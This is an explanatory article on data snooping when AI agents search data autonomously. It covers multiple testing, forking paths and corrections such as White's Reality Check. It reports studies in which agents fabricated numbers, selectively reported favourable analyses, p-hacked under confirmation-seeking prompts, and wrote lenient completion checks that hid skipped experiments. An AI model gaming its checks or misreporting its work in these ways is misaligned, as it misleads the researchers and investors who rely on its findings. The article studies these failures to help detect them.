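# Guarding against data snooping when AI agents search autonomously for discoveries

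## What is data snooping, and why does automated search make it worse?

Data snooping means using the same data to find a pattern and to test it. Any sizeable dataset contains patterns that arose by chance. A search for the most striking pattern tends to find one of these, and testing it on the same data will make it look real. Economists and statisticians have worried about this for decades, under names such as data dredging, p-hacking and data mining. The worry has grown because researchers, companies and investors now use AI agents to do the searching. These are language models that run code and tools in a loop and decide their own next step. Each evaluation of a candidate hypothesis, trading strategy or method of analysis on the data counts as one trial. An agent can run thousands of trials and report the best.

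In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski simulated 100 people with five demographic characteristics and six behavioural indicators, all of them random noise, and asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whether the data held any interesting patterns. Within a few minutes, it reported that people with more education had fewer monthly leisure activities, with a p-value of 0.019, which most researchers would call significant. It also supplied a graph and a possible reason for the slight upturn among postgraduates. Claude did not correct for multiple tests until Kucharski asked whether the analysis was robust, given how many things it had compared. It then counted about 25 tests, calculated a corrected p-value of 0.475 and withdrew the finding.

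### The basic terms

The null hypothesis is the assumption that there is no real effect, for example that a drug does nothing or that education and leisure have no connection. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one seen if the null hypothesis is true. People often misread it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true, an error the American Statistical Association tried to correct in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016). By convention, a result is significant when its p-value is below 0.05. A false positive, or Type I error, is a significant result when the null hypothesis is true, and under the 0.05 convention this happens in about one in every twenty tests of true null hypotheses.

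That rate describes a single test, chosen in advance. For $m$ independent tests at threshold $\alpha$, all of true null hypotheses, the chance of at least one false positive is

$$1-(1-\alpha)^m.$$

Jafari and Ansari-Pour (2018), in *Why, When and How to Adjust Your P Values?*, calculate this probability at the usual threshold of 0.05 as 64% for 20 tests and 99.4% for 100. Statisticians call it the family-wise error rate. For Claude's 25 tests the formula gives 72%, so at least one spurious finding was likely before the agent opened the file. Real tests are often correlated because they share variables or people, and the FDA, the US drug regulator, notes in its guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) that such tests may inflate the error rate less than independent ones.

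The Bonferroni correction is the simplest remedy. It divides the threshold by the number of tests or, equivalently, multiplies each p-value by that number, which is how 0.019 became 0.475. Geneticists who scan a million variants therefore require a p-value below 0.00000005. Such a strict threshold also excludes real effects of modest size. A less strict approach is to limit the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of reported discoveries that are false. For example, five false discoveries among 100 reported would be consistent with an FDR limit of 5%, but would fail a standard that allows no false positives.

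Either remedy needs an accurate count of the trials, and the rest of Kucharski's example suggests that the agent's count was unreliable. He gave the same noise to a fresh session, which reported new findings, the strongest being that women reported about twice as many leisure activities as men (p = 0.0001). Multiplying that by 25 gives 0.0025, which is still significant; it would take 500 tests to bring it up to 0.05. Kucharski does not give the second session's count, so the cause could be a very wide search, a test whose assumptions the data violated, or a rare fluke in one simulated dataset. The result also casts doubt on the first session's count. Claude had described that run as covering all pairwise correlations and group comparisons, and had called the education result the strongest, but a simple comparison of women with men on the same leisure variable should have given a stronger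 result. Pairing each demographic variable with each behavioural one already makes 30 tests, so "about 25" was probably the agent's estimate of what it had done, and the corrected 0.475 depends on that estimate.

Held-out data, which are kept away from the search and used only to check what it found, remove the need to count how many tests the search ran. *Common Misteaks*, a University of Texas teaching site on statistical errors, recommends dividing the data at random before looking at them and using one part for discovery. A pattern that arose by chance in that part would recur in the other only by chance. But many fields have little data to hold back. There is only one history of the stock market, for example, and most analysts have already seen it.

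In finance, this problem is called backtest overfitting. A backtest simulates how a trading strategy would have performed on past data. It is usually scored by the Sharpe ratio, which is the strategy's average return above a benchmark divided by the variability of that return. A strategy that beats its benchmark by 6% a year, with a variability of 12%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. *Backtest overfitting in financial markets* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2016) describes how overfitting comes from trying many variations of a strategy on the same past data. The variation with the best score fits the quirks of that data and often performs worse on new data.

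### Three ways to snoop

An agent can test many hypotheses, try many analyses of one hypothesis, or let earlier results guide its search and then present the same data as proof. It may do all three in one session. The distinction matters because a correction for one may not address another.

Trying many hypotheses is the classic form of data snooping. *A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (White, 2000) illustrates it with an old swindle. A newsletter publisher tells half of a mailing list that the market will rise next week and the other half that it will fall, then repeats this each week with only the people who received the correct forecast. If the list starts with 6,400 names, 200 people will have seen five correct forecasts after five weeks. The record each of them saw is accurate, but nothing they received tells them about the 6,200 people who were sent a wrong forecast.

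*AutoDiscovery* (2025) describes an agent system that starts from a dataset without a research question. It proposes and tests hypotheses until its budget runs out, favouring results that surprise the language model. In a study of more than 500 hypotheses, 67% of the discoveries that surprised the model also surprised domain experts. This is useful in a research assistant, but it makes false positives harder to control because surprising hypotheses are less often true. Suppose a search tests 1,000 hypotheses at the 0.05 threshold and detects 80% of the real effects. About 6% of its significant results are false if half of the hypotheses are true, but about 86% are false if only one in a hundred is true.

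Trying many analyses of one hypothesis is harder to notice than testing many hypotheses, because there is only one question. Analysts must choose whom to include, what to adjust for and how to measure the outcome, and each choice usually has several defensible options. Statisticians call these choices forking paths. Human researchers face them too. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) starts from the fact that one dataset can support different justifiable analyses of the same question.

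In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents the same American health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer depressive symptoms, and the other to find no correlation. Both agents could vary the weighting, the sample, the adjustments and the construction of the outcome, as long as their choices were defensible. The first agent reported a small protective association (p = 0.0006), and the second reported no significant association (p = 0.855).

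The two estimates are closer than you would expect from those p-values. In common units, the first agent's effect was −0.0045 points on the depression questionnaire per unit of vitamin D, which falls within the second agent's 95% confidence interval of −0.0050 to +0.0060. That interval was more than twice as wide as the first agent's, so the second agent got its null result partly by choosing a less precise analysis, which is an easy way to make an effect lose statistical significance. Both agents were instructed to reach their conclusions, so the experiment shows how much room analysis choices leave for reaching a desired result, but not how often agents exploit that room unprompted.

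Forking paths do harm even when the agent runs a single test. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, give the example of an agent that studies a minimum-wage increase, notices a larger employment response among teenagers than among adults, and tests the teenagers. The agent may compute and describe that test correctly, but it would have tested the adults if their response had been larger, so chance had two opportunities to produce a false positive. If the policy affected neither group and the agent picks whichever has the smaller p-value, it will report a false positive 9.75% of the time instead of 5%. Wasserstein and Lazar point out that people create the same problem when they choose what to present based on the results, even if they run no formal series of tests.

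Steering is the form of data snooping that comes most naturally to agents, because they use the last result to pick the next step. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) demonstrated this in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* by giving Claude Code agents identical data but opposing prior beliefs, such as for and against immigration. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, with all earlier results in view, then chose one of its 100 models to report. The opposing camps got nearly identical results in the first round, but the gap between them widened with each round and again when the agents chose which model to report.

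Counting trials does not fix this. Suppose an agent tests 20 unrelated noise variables as predictors of a company's sales. None predicts anything, but each correlates slightly with sales by chance, either positively or negatively. The agent then adds all 20 into one index, flipping the sign of each variable that correlated negatively. The individual correlations are about 0.8 standard errors from zero on average, and because they now all point the same way, the index's correlation is about $20 \times 0.8/\sqrt{20} \approx 3.6$ standard errors from zero. Its p-value is near 0.0004. A Bonferroni correction for all 21 trials raises that to about 0.008, which is still significant even though the index is noise. The correction assumes 21 tests fixed beforehand, but the agent used the first 20 results to choose the last test from roughly a million possible ways to assign signs to 20 variables.

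Existing systems have this problem. The search agent in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) refines a seed hypothesis over several steps and divides its significance threshold by the number of steps. This is better than no correction, but each refinement depends on earlier results, and an outer loop launches many such cycles. Gunsilius and colleagues found that when agents corrected their own p-values for multiple tests, this did not restore the promised error rate because, as in the index example, the data had shaped the list of tests.

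### What an agent changes

A determined analyst in 1990 could have used all of these mechanisms, but was limited by time. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, a complete agent run took roughly 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, or nine seconds and less than two cents for each of its 100 models. Gunsilius and colleagues cite a survey from early 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of economists, already used coding agents regularly.

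Companies see the same change in their product tests. Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026), in *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale*, describe an agent at Meta that helps staff analyse A/B tests, which compare versions of a product across groups of users. Trying a new metric or time window used to take an analyst hours and now takes seconds. One user asked the agent whether any seven-day period showed a significant effect. In a four-week experiment, answering that question means checking 22 overlapping windows. In a number of sessions, the agent recommended dropping the days with unfavourable readings. Meta now audits completed sessions for such searches. The audit allows people to look anywhere while debugging, but teams are expected to base launch decisions on the metrics, success criteria and duration they fixed before the experiment began.

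Because automated search is fast, the person in charge can also miss how many analyses failed. An analyst who spends three weeks on 40 failed models remembers that there were failures, but someone who types a request and reads a summary sees only the best result, with a graph and an explanation. In Kucharski's second session, every spurious finding came with a paragraph on why it mattered. Reading the summary carefully does not solve this problem. Miao and colleagues gave reviewers the kind of summary a published paper would contain and asked whether each analysis had a major methodological error. An AI reviewer passed 137 of 160 reports, and a majority of human experts passed 31 of a sample of 40, although the reports reached opposing conclusions. Most of the analyses were sound individually, and reviewers could not see from the reports that anyone had selected among them.

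For this reason Wasserstein and Lazar ask researchers to disclose how many hypotheses they explored, every analysis they ran and every p-value they computed. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) observe in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* that financial analysts rarely report how many configurations they tried, so investors cannot judge the overfitting. The builders of research agents do somewhat better. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems and found that 16 disclose how they selected their results, but only nine release the random seeds or execution traces that would let an outsider retrace a run. The count of 16 is uncertain, because a second coder working from abstracts agreed with the original coding of that item only 60% of the time.

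But an agent can meet the demand for full disclosure far more easily than a person can, because software can record every trial as it happens, including failures, in a complete trial ledger. Miao and colleagues could trace their widening gap because they had logged every round, whereas studies that give many human teams the same dataset usually collect only each team's final analysis. An agent can also start over with no memory of its earlier analyses, whereas a person who has noticed the teenagers can't forget them. Gunsilius and colleagues reset their agents, give them altered versions of the data with the same prompt, and record how often they choose the same analysis again.

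A ledger or a replay covers only what the agent did. If the user looks at the first answer, rewords the prompt and tries again, the user's changes are also part of the search. Gunsilius and colleagues exclude that case by assuming that nobody revises the prompt in response to the data. A ledger or a replay also omits other people's earlier searches of the same public dataset. White noted in 2000 that accounting for those searches would require the results of every model those people had tried.

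## How often do AI agents report findings that are not there?

AI agents produce unreliable findings in different ways, so no single error rate answers this question. Some agents report data or experiments that never existed. Others run real analyses but report only the favourable ones. Two agents can also each run one defensible analysis, describe it honestly and still disagree. Readers can detect invented results by comparing a paper with the files behind it. Selective reporting calls for a record of every trial and a correction for the number of trials. Disagreement between honest analyses shows up only when several agents analyse the same data.

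Most measurements are indirect. In real data nobody knows the right answer, so researchers compare agents' reports with published null results, the agents' log files, or other agents' reports. In datasets built to contain no effects, researchers can count false positives exactly, and they have measured rates of 54% to 98% among agents.

### Invented and misdescribed results

In May 2026 Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told a research integrity conference in Vancouver that two AI research systems had breached scientific norms. Library Learning Space (2026), which carried the opening of the report in *Science*, named them as Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2. Both systems plan, run and write up machine learning experiments, and AI Scientist was the first AI system to get an original paper through peer review. The breaches included invented data and selective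 reporting and were not obvious, according to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*.

Earlier work from Shah's group helps explain why people miss such problems. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) ran controlled experiments on two open-source systems of this type. They looked for unsuitable benchmarks, leaked test data, misused metrics, and selection of results after seeing them. They found several of these problems, of varying severity, and could detect them far better from the logs and code than from the finished paper alone. Users can run these systems on different language models, so the results apply to the combinations of system and model they tested.

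Agents also invent results for mundane reasons. In pilot runs for *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), a faulty set-up stopped some agents from opening the data files, but they still wrote confident reports with made-up numbers. Others, working on a well-known dataset about football referees, reported the published result they recalled from training.

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) audited a larger set of AI-written papers, and 114 of the 135 failed its integrity check. Scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, each proposed unpublished follow-ups to their own work and listed the conditions a good paper would have to meet. Nine agents each wrote 15 follow-up papers and submitted their code and logs with them. A grading agent running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then checked the papers against those records, and one broken condition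 was enough to fail the integrity check.

Most of those failures were not data snooping. The grader could flag a paper for several defects, and it found a mismatch between paper and code in 90 papers, numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence in 85, and claims of work the agent had never done in 68. Only one category was plainly snooping, the use of held-out data during development, which occurred in 23 papers, about one in six. Another 21 papers drew misleading comparisons or conclusions, and some of those may also have resulted from selection.

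*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) rechecked the grader's verdicts and found that many failures were small. One paper claimed 400 passes through the training data, but the logs showed 320. Another claimed ten repeat runs when the agent had completed nine. The study also traced 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand and found that 53 lacked support. Of these, 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. The other six had no source in the files, though some looked like quotations from earlier literature or calculations that the agent never saved.

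These errors look more like poor record-keeping than fraud, which is consistent with how the agents check their own work. Lee and colleagues read 64 transcripts and found lenient self-checking in 58. In one case, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments out of its schedule, then wrote a completion check based on that same schedule, so the check showed 41 of 41 runs complete.

Sloppiness can still produce a false finding. Some papers reported the result of a single run as the average over several, and if that run happened to go well, readers will mistake luck for performance. Automated checks can miss this because the number does appear in the files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that checking only whether a reported value appeared in an agent's output let through 87–95% of the unsupported numbers.

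The figure of 114 also depends on which model grades the papers. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of them, it passed 12, whereas GPT-6 Astra had passed six. Nobody has established which model's grades are closer to a human expert's.

### Selective reporting

Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of selective reporting in *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* P-hacking means trying analyses until one gives a significant p-value. They gave Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, data from four political science papers that had published null results, and ran 640 sessions under eight different prompts. Both agents produced estimates close to the published ones when asked for an ordinary analysis, and generally refused when asked outright to inflate the results, describing the request as misconduct. But when prompts made the same search sound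 like legitimate work, both agents tried many versions of the statistical model and reported the most favourable. The inflation was worse for research designs that leave the analyst more choices.

The good default behaviour is encouraging, but the test may make the agents look better than they are. All four papers were already public, so an agent could have known the answer before it opened the data, as some did with the football referees. An agent exploring a new dataset has no published null result to guide it.

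Bertran and colleagues got a less reassuring result with older models. They launched 4,946 runs of agents built on two Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and two versions of Qwen3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Each agent tested a fixed hypothesis by estimating a fixed quantity on one of three datasets: the referee data, a randomised trial of AI assistance for programmers, and a long-running survey of American voters. The researchers varied the framing, which was neutral, sceptical of the hypothesis, favourable to it, or openly seeking confirmation. The strongest framing encouraged p-hacking. A separate AI auditor read each transcript and excluded runs with invalid methods or missing results.

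The auditor excluded 21–23% of runs when the framing was neutral or only expressed a sceptical or favourable opinion of the hypothesis, but 53% and 57% under the two framings that asked the agent to confirm it. Not all of the excluded runs involved manipulation, because the Qwen agents often cut their reports short or mixed up variables. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives a cleaner comparison, with 5% of its runs excluded under the neutral framing and 48% under the strongest one.

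Auditing did not remove the effect. Among the runs that passed the audit, the share of agents that judged the hypothesis supported differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the sceptical framing and the strongest confirmation-seeking one. The largest gap came from the randomised trial, although people usually regard randomisation as the best protection against a motivated analyst. Confirmation-seeking agents removed outliers from that dataset much more often. In the voter survey, they tended to drop the survey weights, which the sceptical agents mostly kept. Each of these choices is defensible, so an auditor looking at one run has little reason to object.

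Pressure can also change how an agent words its conclusion without changing its numbers. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each on a well-known question about immigration and social policy. Giving the agents a prior belief changed some of their methods but had no meaningful effect on their estimates or verdicts, whereas opposing beliefs led to opposite conclusions in the experiment by Miao and colleagues. Explicitly asking the agents to confirm the hypothesis had little effect on Codex but substantially changed Claude Code's interpretations, without a comparable change in its estimates. Adjusting p-values would not catch this problem, because it is in the interpretation.

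All of these experiments show what agents do under pressure. There is less evidence about what they do unprompted, but some of it is more troubling. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a case from InnovationEval, a test of AI research ability that the research group Epoch AI published in October 2026. The agents engaged in data snooping when given only a goal to beat. They ran many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. Their transcripts show that they were aware of the practice. Once the evaluators removed the selection that the task did not allow, little of the claimed improvement remained.

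The economist Scott Cunningham, who writes the newsletter causalinf, saw the same habit in Claude Code's logs while giving it various cues about the minimum wage. The agent would run a model, look at the estimate, and say it would try another because the effect was not what it had expected. He had made the agents read a review article full of warnings about the method they were using.

By contrast, the grader in *Into the Unknown* recorded failures on only 5% of the criteria about selective reporting. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also describe test-set leakage as rare in that benchmark, which is hard to reconcile with the 23 papers that Lee and colleagues flagged for using held-out data. The two teams may have grouped the criteria differently. The 5% includes only selective reporting that the grader could see, and the grader had to search working directories that sometimes held many gigabytes.

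### Honest variation between agents

Economists use the term "nonstandard error" for the spread of estimates among analysts who share the same data. The term is modeled on the standard error, which measures how much an estimate would vary across random samples.

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading records for a large American stock fund, about seven billion rows. Each agent, 100 running Sonnet 4.6 and 50 running Opus 4.6, worked alone to test six hypotheses about whether the market had changed. One hypothesis concerned the gap between buying and selling prices, which the instructions defined exactly. All 150 agents found that the gap had narrowed, with a median estimate of about 6.2% a year.

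Agents testing another hypothesis were asked only whether daily trading volume had changed. Ninety agents measured volume in dollars and found that it grew about 6% a year. The other 60 counted shares and found that it fell almost 5% a year. Both answers are right because the fund's price roughly doubled over the period, so fewer shares could still be worth more money. Agents within each group agreed closely, so nearly all of the disagreement came from the ambiguous word "volume".

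Honest variation between runs becomes data snooping when someone chooses which result to report. At the rates that Gao and Xiao observed, a user who hoped to show that volume had fallen would get that answer from 40% of runs. Five runs would have a 92% chance of producing it at least once ($1-0.6^5 \approx 0.92$) and would cost about $16 at the median price of $3.17 per run. All five reports could be truthful, and the user would need to show only one that found a fall in volume.

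Agreement between agents is not good evidence either, because copies of a model tend to make the same choices. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used one family of statistics, and all 50 Opus agents used another. A user who ran Opus 50 times might take that unanimity as a sign that the method was correct.

Gao and Xiao also tested whether feedback would make the agents' estimates converge. Written reviews from other AI agents caused many to change their methods, but the spread of estimates stayed about the same. When the agents saw the five highest-rated reports, the spread among agents using the same measure often shrank by 80–99%. Much of this was imitation. For example, the top reports on trading volume were split between measuring it in dollars and in shares. After seeing them, 78 of the 90 agents who had used dollars switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 who had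 used shares switched to dollars.

The model for this experiment was the #fincap project, in which 164 teams of human researchers tested six hypotheses on the same data from a European futures market. The human teams' estimates varied about as much as the standard error of any single estimate, so an outsider reading one team's paper would have underestimated the uncertainty considerably. Gao and Xiao compare their agents with those teams:

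| | Human teams (#fincap) | Claude Code agents |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 164 teams | 150 agents |
| How they estimated change over time | 58% relative changes between periods, 35% a linear trend, 6% log-differences | All used a linear trend |
| Effect of feedback on the spread | Fell 47% over four stages | No change after reviews; often fell 80–99% within a measure after top reports |
| Cost | About 27 person-years, or roughly $2.7 million | $1,558 |

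The comparison is loose because the two projects share only one hypothesis and use different markets and periods. Gao and Xiao's instructions also asked for an average change per year, which may have nudged the agents towards a linear trend. They cite a closer match by Huang and colleagues (2026), who ran GPT-5.2 158 times on the #fincap data and found that the agents kept to a narrow set of analyses. But those agents wrote their code without seeing the data, so they could not react to it. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude the opposite, that coding agents can match or exceed the methodological diversity of human researchers. How much agents vary their methods probably depends on the question and the model. But if they tend to follow fewer paths than people, a small spread in their results could hide errors that they all share.

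### Default behaviour and newer models

Most of the evidence that agents report results faithfully comes from short tasks with a clear question and an established method. In these tasks, current agents rarely seem to distort results on their own initiative, and they often refuse requests to do so. Evidence of distortion comes from longer, less structured tasks in which the agent has a target to beat and can choose how to reach it. An autonomous search for discoveries resembles these longer tasks, so the reassuring results from Asher and colleagues may transfer poorly to it.

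Some ways of scoring agents could encourage false findings. In one *Into the Unknown* project, GPT-5.6 Sol made a serious effort to improve a method, saw that it still missed its targets, and reported the shortfall. Lee and colleagues count this as a failure to persist, which is reasonable if the aim is to solve the scientist's problem. But stopping and reporting the disappointing result was right from the standpoint of data snooping, because an agent that learns never to stop until something works will eventually find something that appears to work by chance.

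Measurements of this type also go out of date quickly. Bertran and colleagues tested Claude models from late 2025, and by the time Lee and colleagues ran their benchmark in the second half of 2026 Anthropic had released several newer generations. Their results for each agent show how much can change between versions:

| Agent | Papers that passed the integrity check (of 15) | Share of integrity criteria met | Papers that used held-out data in development |
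|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 60% | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 67% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90% | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 89% | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 98% | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 65% | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57% | 3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54% | 2 |

Claude Opus 5 did slightly worse than Opus 4.8, and then Opus 5.5 improved sharply. The number of papers whose figures contradicted the evidence fell from 14 for Opus 5 to five for Opus 5.5. One model's failure rate is therefore a poor guide to the next model, which may be worse. GPT-6 Astra led, but the grader ran on the same model. When Claude Opus 5.5 regraded the sample, it also ranked OpenAI's agents first as a group.

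The last column changed much less than the others. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 each used held-out data in two papers, although Opus 5.5 was far more accurate about what it had done. The counts are too small to establish a trend, but snooping may be harder to reduce than misreporting. A developer can train an agent to copy numbers correctly from its files, but training will not settle whether "trading volume" means dollars or shares, and accurate reporting does not limit how many analyses an agent tries.

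## How can the best of many results be tested fairly?

An ordinary p-value compares a result with what one candidate, chosen in advance, would achieve by luck. A search through 1,000 candidates has 1,000 chances to be lucky, so the fair comparison for its best result is the best result that 1,000 useless candidates would produce.

The formula for the chance of at least one false positive would be enough if the candidates were independent, but the candidates in a search usually overlap. A rule that trades on the average price of the last 50 days makes almost the same trades as one that uses 51, yet a Bonferroni correction counts them as two separate tests. A fair test needs the distribution of the highest score among these particular candidates when none of them is any good. No general formula gives that distribution, but the Reality Check, which the economist Halbert White published in 2000,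 estimates it from the data.

### White's Reality Check

The test starts by scoring every candidate against a benchmark, such as holding cash or simply owning the market. Let $f_{k,t}$ be the amount by which candidate $k$ beat the benchmark on day $t$, and $\bar f_k$ its average over $n$ days. With $l$ candidates, the null hypothesis is that even the best has no true advantage:

$$H_0:\ \max_{k=1,\dots,l} E(f_k)\le 0.$$

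The test statistic is the best score in the search, scaled by the length of the data:

$$V=\max_{k=1,\dots,l}\sqrt{n}\,\bar f_k.$$

To learn how large $V$ tends to be by luck, the analyst builds several hundred artificial histories (White suggests 500 or 1,000) by drawing days from the real one with replacement. The analyst draws the days in blocks of random length, because neighbouring days are often related and single draws would destroy that pattern. Each artificial history uses the same days for every candidate, so rules that won and lost together in the real data still do so in the artificial data, and the test does not treat them as independent attempts.

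The artificial histories inherit the luck of the real one. A useless rule that happened to earn 6% will earn about 6% in most of them, so its resampled scores vary around 6% when they should vary around zero. White therefore subtracts each candidate's real average from its resampled average, a step called recentring, and then takes the maximum. For artificial history $i$,

$$V^*_i=\max_{k=1,\dots,l}\sqrt{n}\,(\bar f^*_{k,i}-\bar f_k).$$

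The p-value is the share of the $V^*_i$ that are at least as large as $V$.

In an invented example, an agent backtests four trading rules over 250 days. Their average daily gains over the market, in hundredths of a percentage point, are +6 for A, +2 for B, −1 for C and −12 for D, and the agent reports A. In the first artificial history, the averages are +9, +1, +4 and −16. Subtracting the real averages leaves +3, −1, +5 and −4, and the largest is C's +5. The factor $\sqrt{n}$ is the same everywhere, so it can be left out. Doing the same for ten artificial histories gives this table.

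| Artificial history | A | B | C | D | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | −1 | +5 | −4 | +5 |
| 2 | −4 | −2 | +1 | +2 | +2 |
| 3 | +7 | +4 | −3 | 0 | +7 |
| 4 | −1 | −5 | −2 | +3 | +3 |
| 5 | +2 | +1 | −6 | +8 | +8 |
| 6 | −5 | +1 | +4 | −6 | +4 |
| 7 | 0 | −3 | −4 | −3 | 0 |
| 8 | +3 | +9 | 0 | −4 | +9 |
| 9 | −6 | −2 | +2 | +1 | +2 |
| 10 | +1 | −3 | +3 | +5 | +5 |

Rule A reaches +6 by luck in one history out of ten, so a test of rule A alone gives a p-value of 0.1. The last column reaches +6 in three histories, so the Reality Check p-value is 0.3. It is higher because any of the four rules could reach +6 by luck, and in two of the three histories a rule other than A did.

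White demonstrated the Reality Check on 758 days of the S&P 500 index in the early 1990s. He took 29 indicators of the kind that commodity traders use and built a forecasting model from every possible set of three, 3,654 models in all. The best model predicted the market's direction correctly on 54.7% of days, against 50.8% for a benchmark that used only the average past return. Its p-value was 0.0036 when he tested it as if it were the only model, but 0.204 under the Reality Check. A Bonferroni correction would have multiplied 0.0036 by 3,654 and given the maximum value of 1, which shows how much the overlap between models matters.

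### Poor candidates and Hansen's test

Rule D produced the largest value in the fifth artificial history, even though it had trailed the market by a wide margin. Recentring had raised D's average from −12 to zero, treating D as if it had matched the market, so a lucky draw for D still counted against A.

Kim (2021), in *On the Size Control of the Hybrid Test for Predictive Ability*, explains why White accepted this. The null hypothesis is only that each candidate is no better than the benchmark. In large samples, the distribution of the maximum depends on which candidates exactly equal the benchmark, and this cannot be determined from the data. White assumes the worst case, in which all of them do. Every other possibility makes a high maximum less likely, so the false positive rate stays within the test's stated limit. This assumption reduces statistical power, the ability to detect a real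 effect, because each hopeless candidate can raise the threshold that a good one must pass. An agent that tries thousands of ideas will generate many hopeless ones, including strategies that fail because of a bug.

The economist Peter Hansen published a modified version in 2005, the test of superior predictive ability, which makes two changes. First, it divides each candidate's average by its standard error, so that one highly variable strategy cannot set the threshold for all the others. Second, it no longer treats clear losers as if they matched the benchmark. If a candidate trails the benchmark by more than $\sqrt{2\ln\ln n}$ standard errors, the test leaves its resampled averages at their poor level.

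For 250 days that threshold is about 1.85 standard errors. Rule D has a standard error of about 4.2, judging by the spread of its column in the table, so it trails by almost three standard errors, which is more than the threshold. Its +8 in the fifth history therefore becomes −4, the largest value in that row drops to A's +2, and the p-value falls from 0.3 to 0.2. The first change makes no difference here because the four standard errors are similar. Rule A still fails, but a real effect near the borderline could pass Hansen's test and fail White's. According to *Profitability of simple stationary technical trading rules with high-frequency data* (Chen, Zhou and Wang, 2017), Hansen's test is the more powerful of the two in most circumstances.

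Attempts to improve these tests can easily make them invalid. Kim examined a hybrid test from 2012 that combined White's statistic with a second one and used White's worst-case assumption for both, although it is the worst case only for White's statistic. In Kim's simple example with two candidates, the hybrid test rejects a true null hypothesis more than 11% of the time at a nominal 5% level. Kim proposes a correction, but the error went unnoticed in a specialist's published method, so there is reason to be wary when an agent writes its own variation on a Reality Check mid-analysis.

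### Finding out which candidates pass

A significant Reality Check result supports only the best candidate. An investor who wants to spread money over several strategies, or a biologist with 40 candidate genes, needs to know which ones pass. *Stepwise Multiple Testing as Formalized Data Snooping* (Romano and Wolf, 2005) solves this by repeating the test in rounds while keeping the family-wise error rate at the chosen level in large samples.

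Suppose five independent candidates beat the benchmark by 4.1, 2.28, 2.0, 0.3 and −1 standard errors. If none of the five were truly better than the benchmark, the best would exceed 2.32 standard errors only 5% of the time, so 2.32 is the threshold in the first round. Only the first candidate passes. The procedure sets it aside and lowers the threshold to 2.23, the value for the best of four. The second candidate, at 2.28, now passes. The threshold for the remaining three is 2.12. The best of them scores 2.0, so the procedure stops with two discoveries, one more than a single-round test would have found.

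Lowering the bar keeps the guarantee. Suppose the last three candidates are pure noise. When the procedure might first pass one of them by mistake, it has removed only real candidates, so all three are still in the comparison. The bar is therefore at least as high as it would be for those three alone, a level that the best of three noise candidates clears only 5% of the time.

When candidates overlap, the Romano-Wolf method sets its significance thresholds by resampling, as White's test does. *The Romano-Wolf Multiple Hypothesis Correction in Stata*, which describes software for the method, reports that resampling makes it considerably more powerful than Bonferroni's correction or Holm's, a stepwise refinement of Bonferroni that ignores overlap. Romano and Wolf also recommend dividing each result by its standard error where possible, as Hansen does. Later researchers combined the two approaches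 in a stepwise version of Hansen's test.

### Nearly 8,000 trading rules

The best-known use of the Reality Check is a test of technical trading rules, which turn past prices into signals to buy or sell. In 1992 the economists Brock, Lakonishok and LeBaron had tested 26 of these rules on the Dow Jones Industrial Average from 1897 to 1986. All 26 beat holding cash. The economists warned that data snooping might explain this and that they had no test covering all the rules at once.

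*Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap* (Sullivan, Timmermann and White, 1999) corrects an earlier study of 26 trading rules for data snooping, and it treats those rules as part of a much larger search. Investors had experimented with such rules for a century, and textbooks and newspapers had recorded the ones that worked. Even a researcher who tests a single famous rule is therefore testing one that other people's search had already selected. To approximate that search, the paper uses 7,846 rules from five families that investors had used during the period, with a wide range of settings for each. These rules are much more varied than the original 26, which matters because the correction covers only the kinds of rule in the set.

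The table gives the best of the 7,846 rules in each period, judged by average return.

| Market and period | Best rule's annual return | p-value for that rule alone | Reality Check p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dow, 1897–1986 | 18.7% | below 0.002 | below 0.002 |
| Dow, 1987–1996 | 14.4% | 0.004 | 0.341 |
| S&P 500 futures, 1984–1996 | 9.4% | 0.042 | 0.908 |

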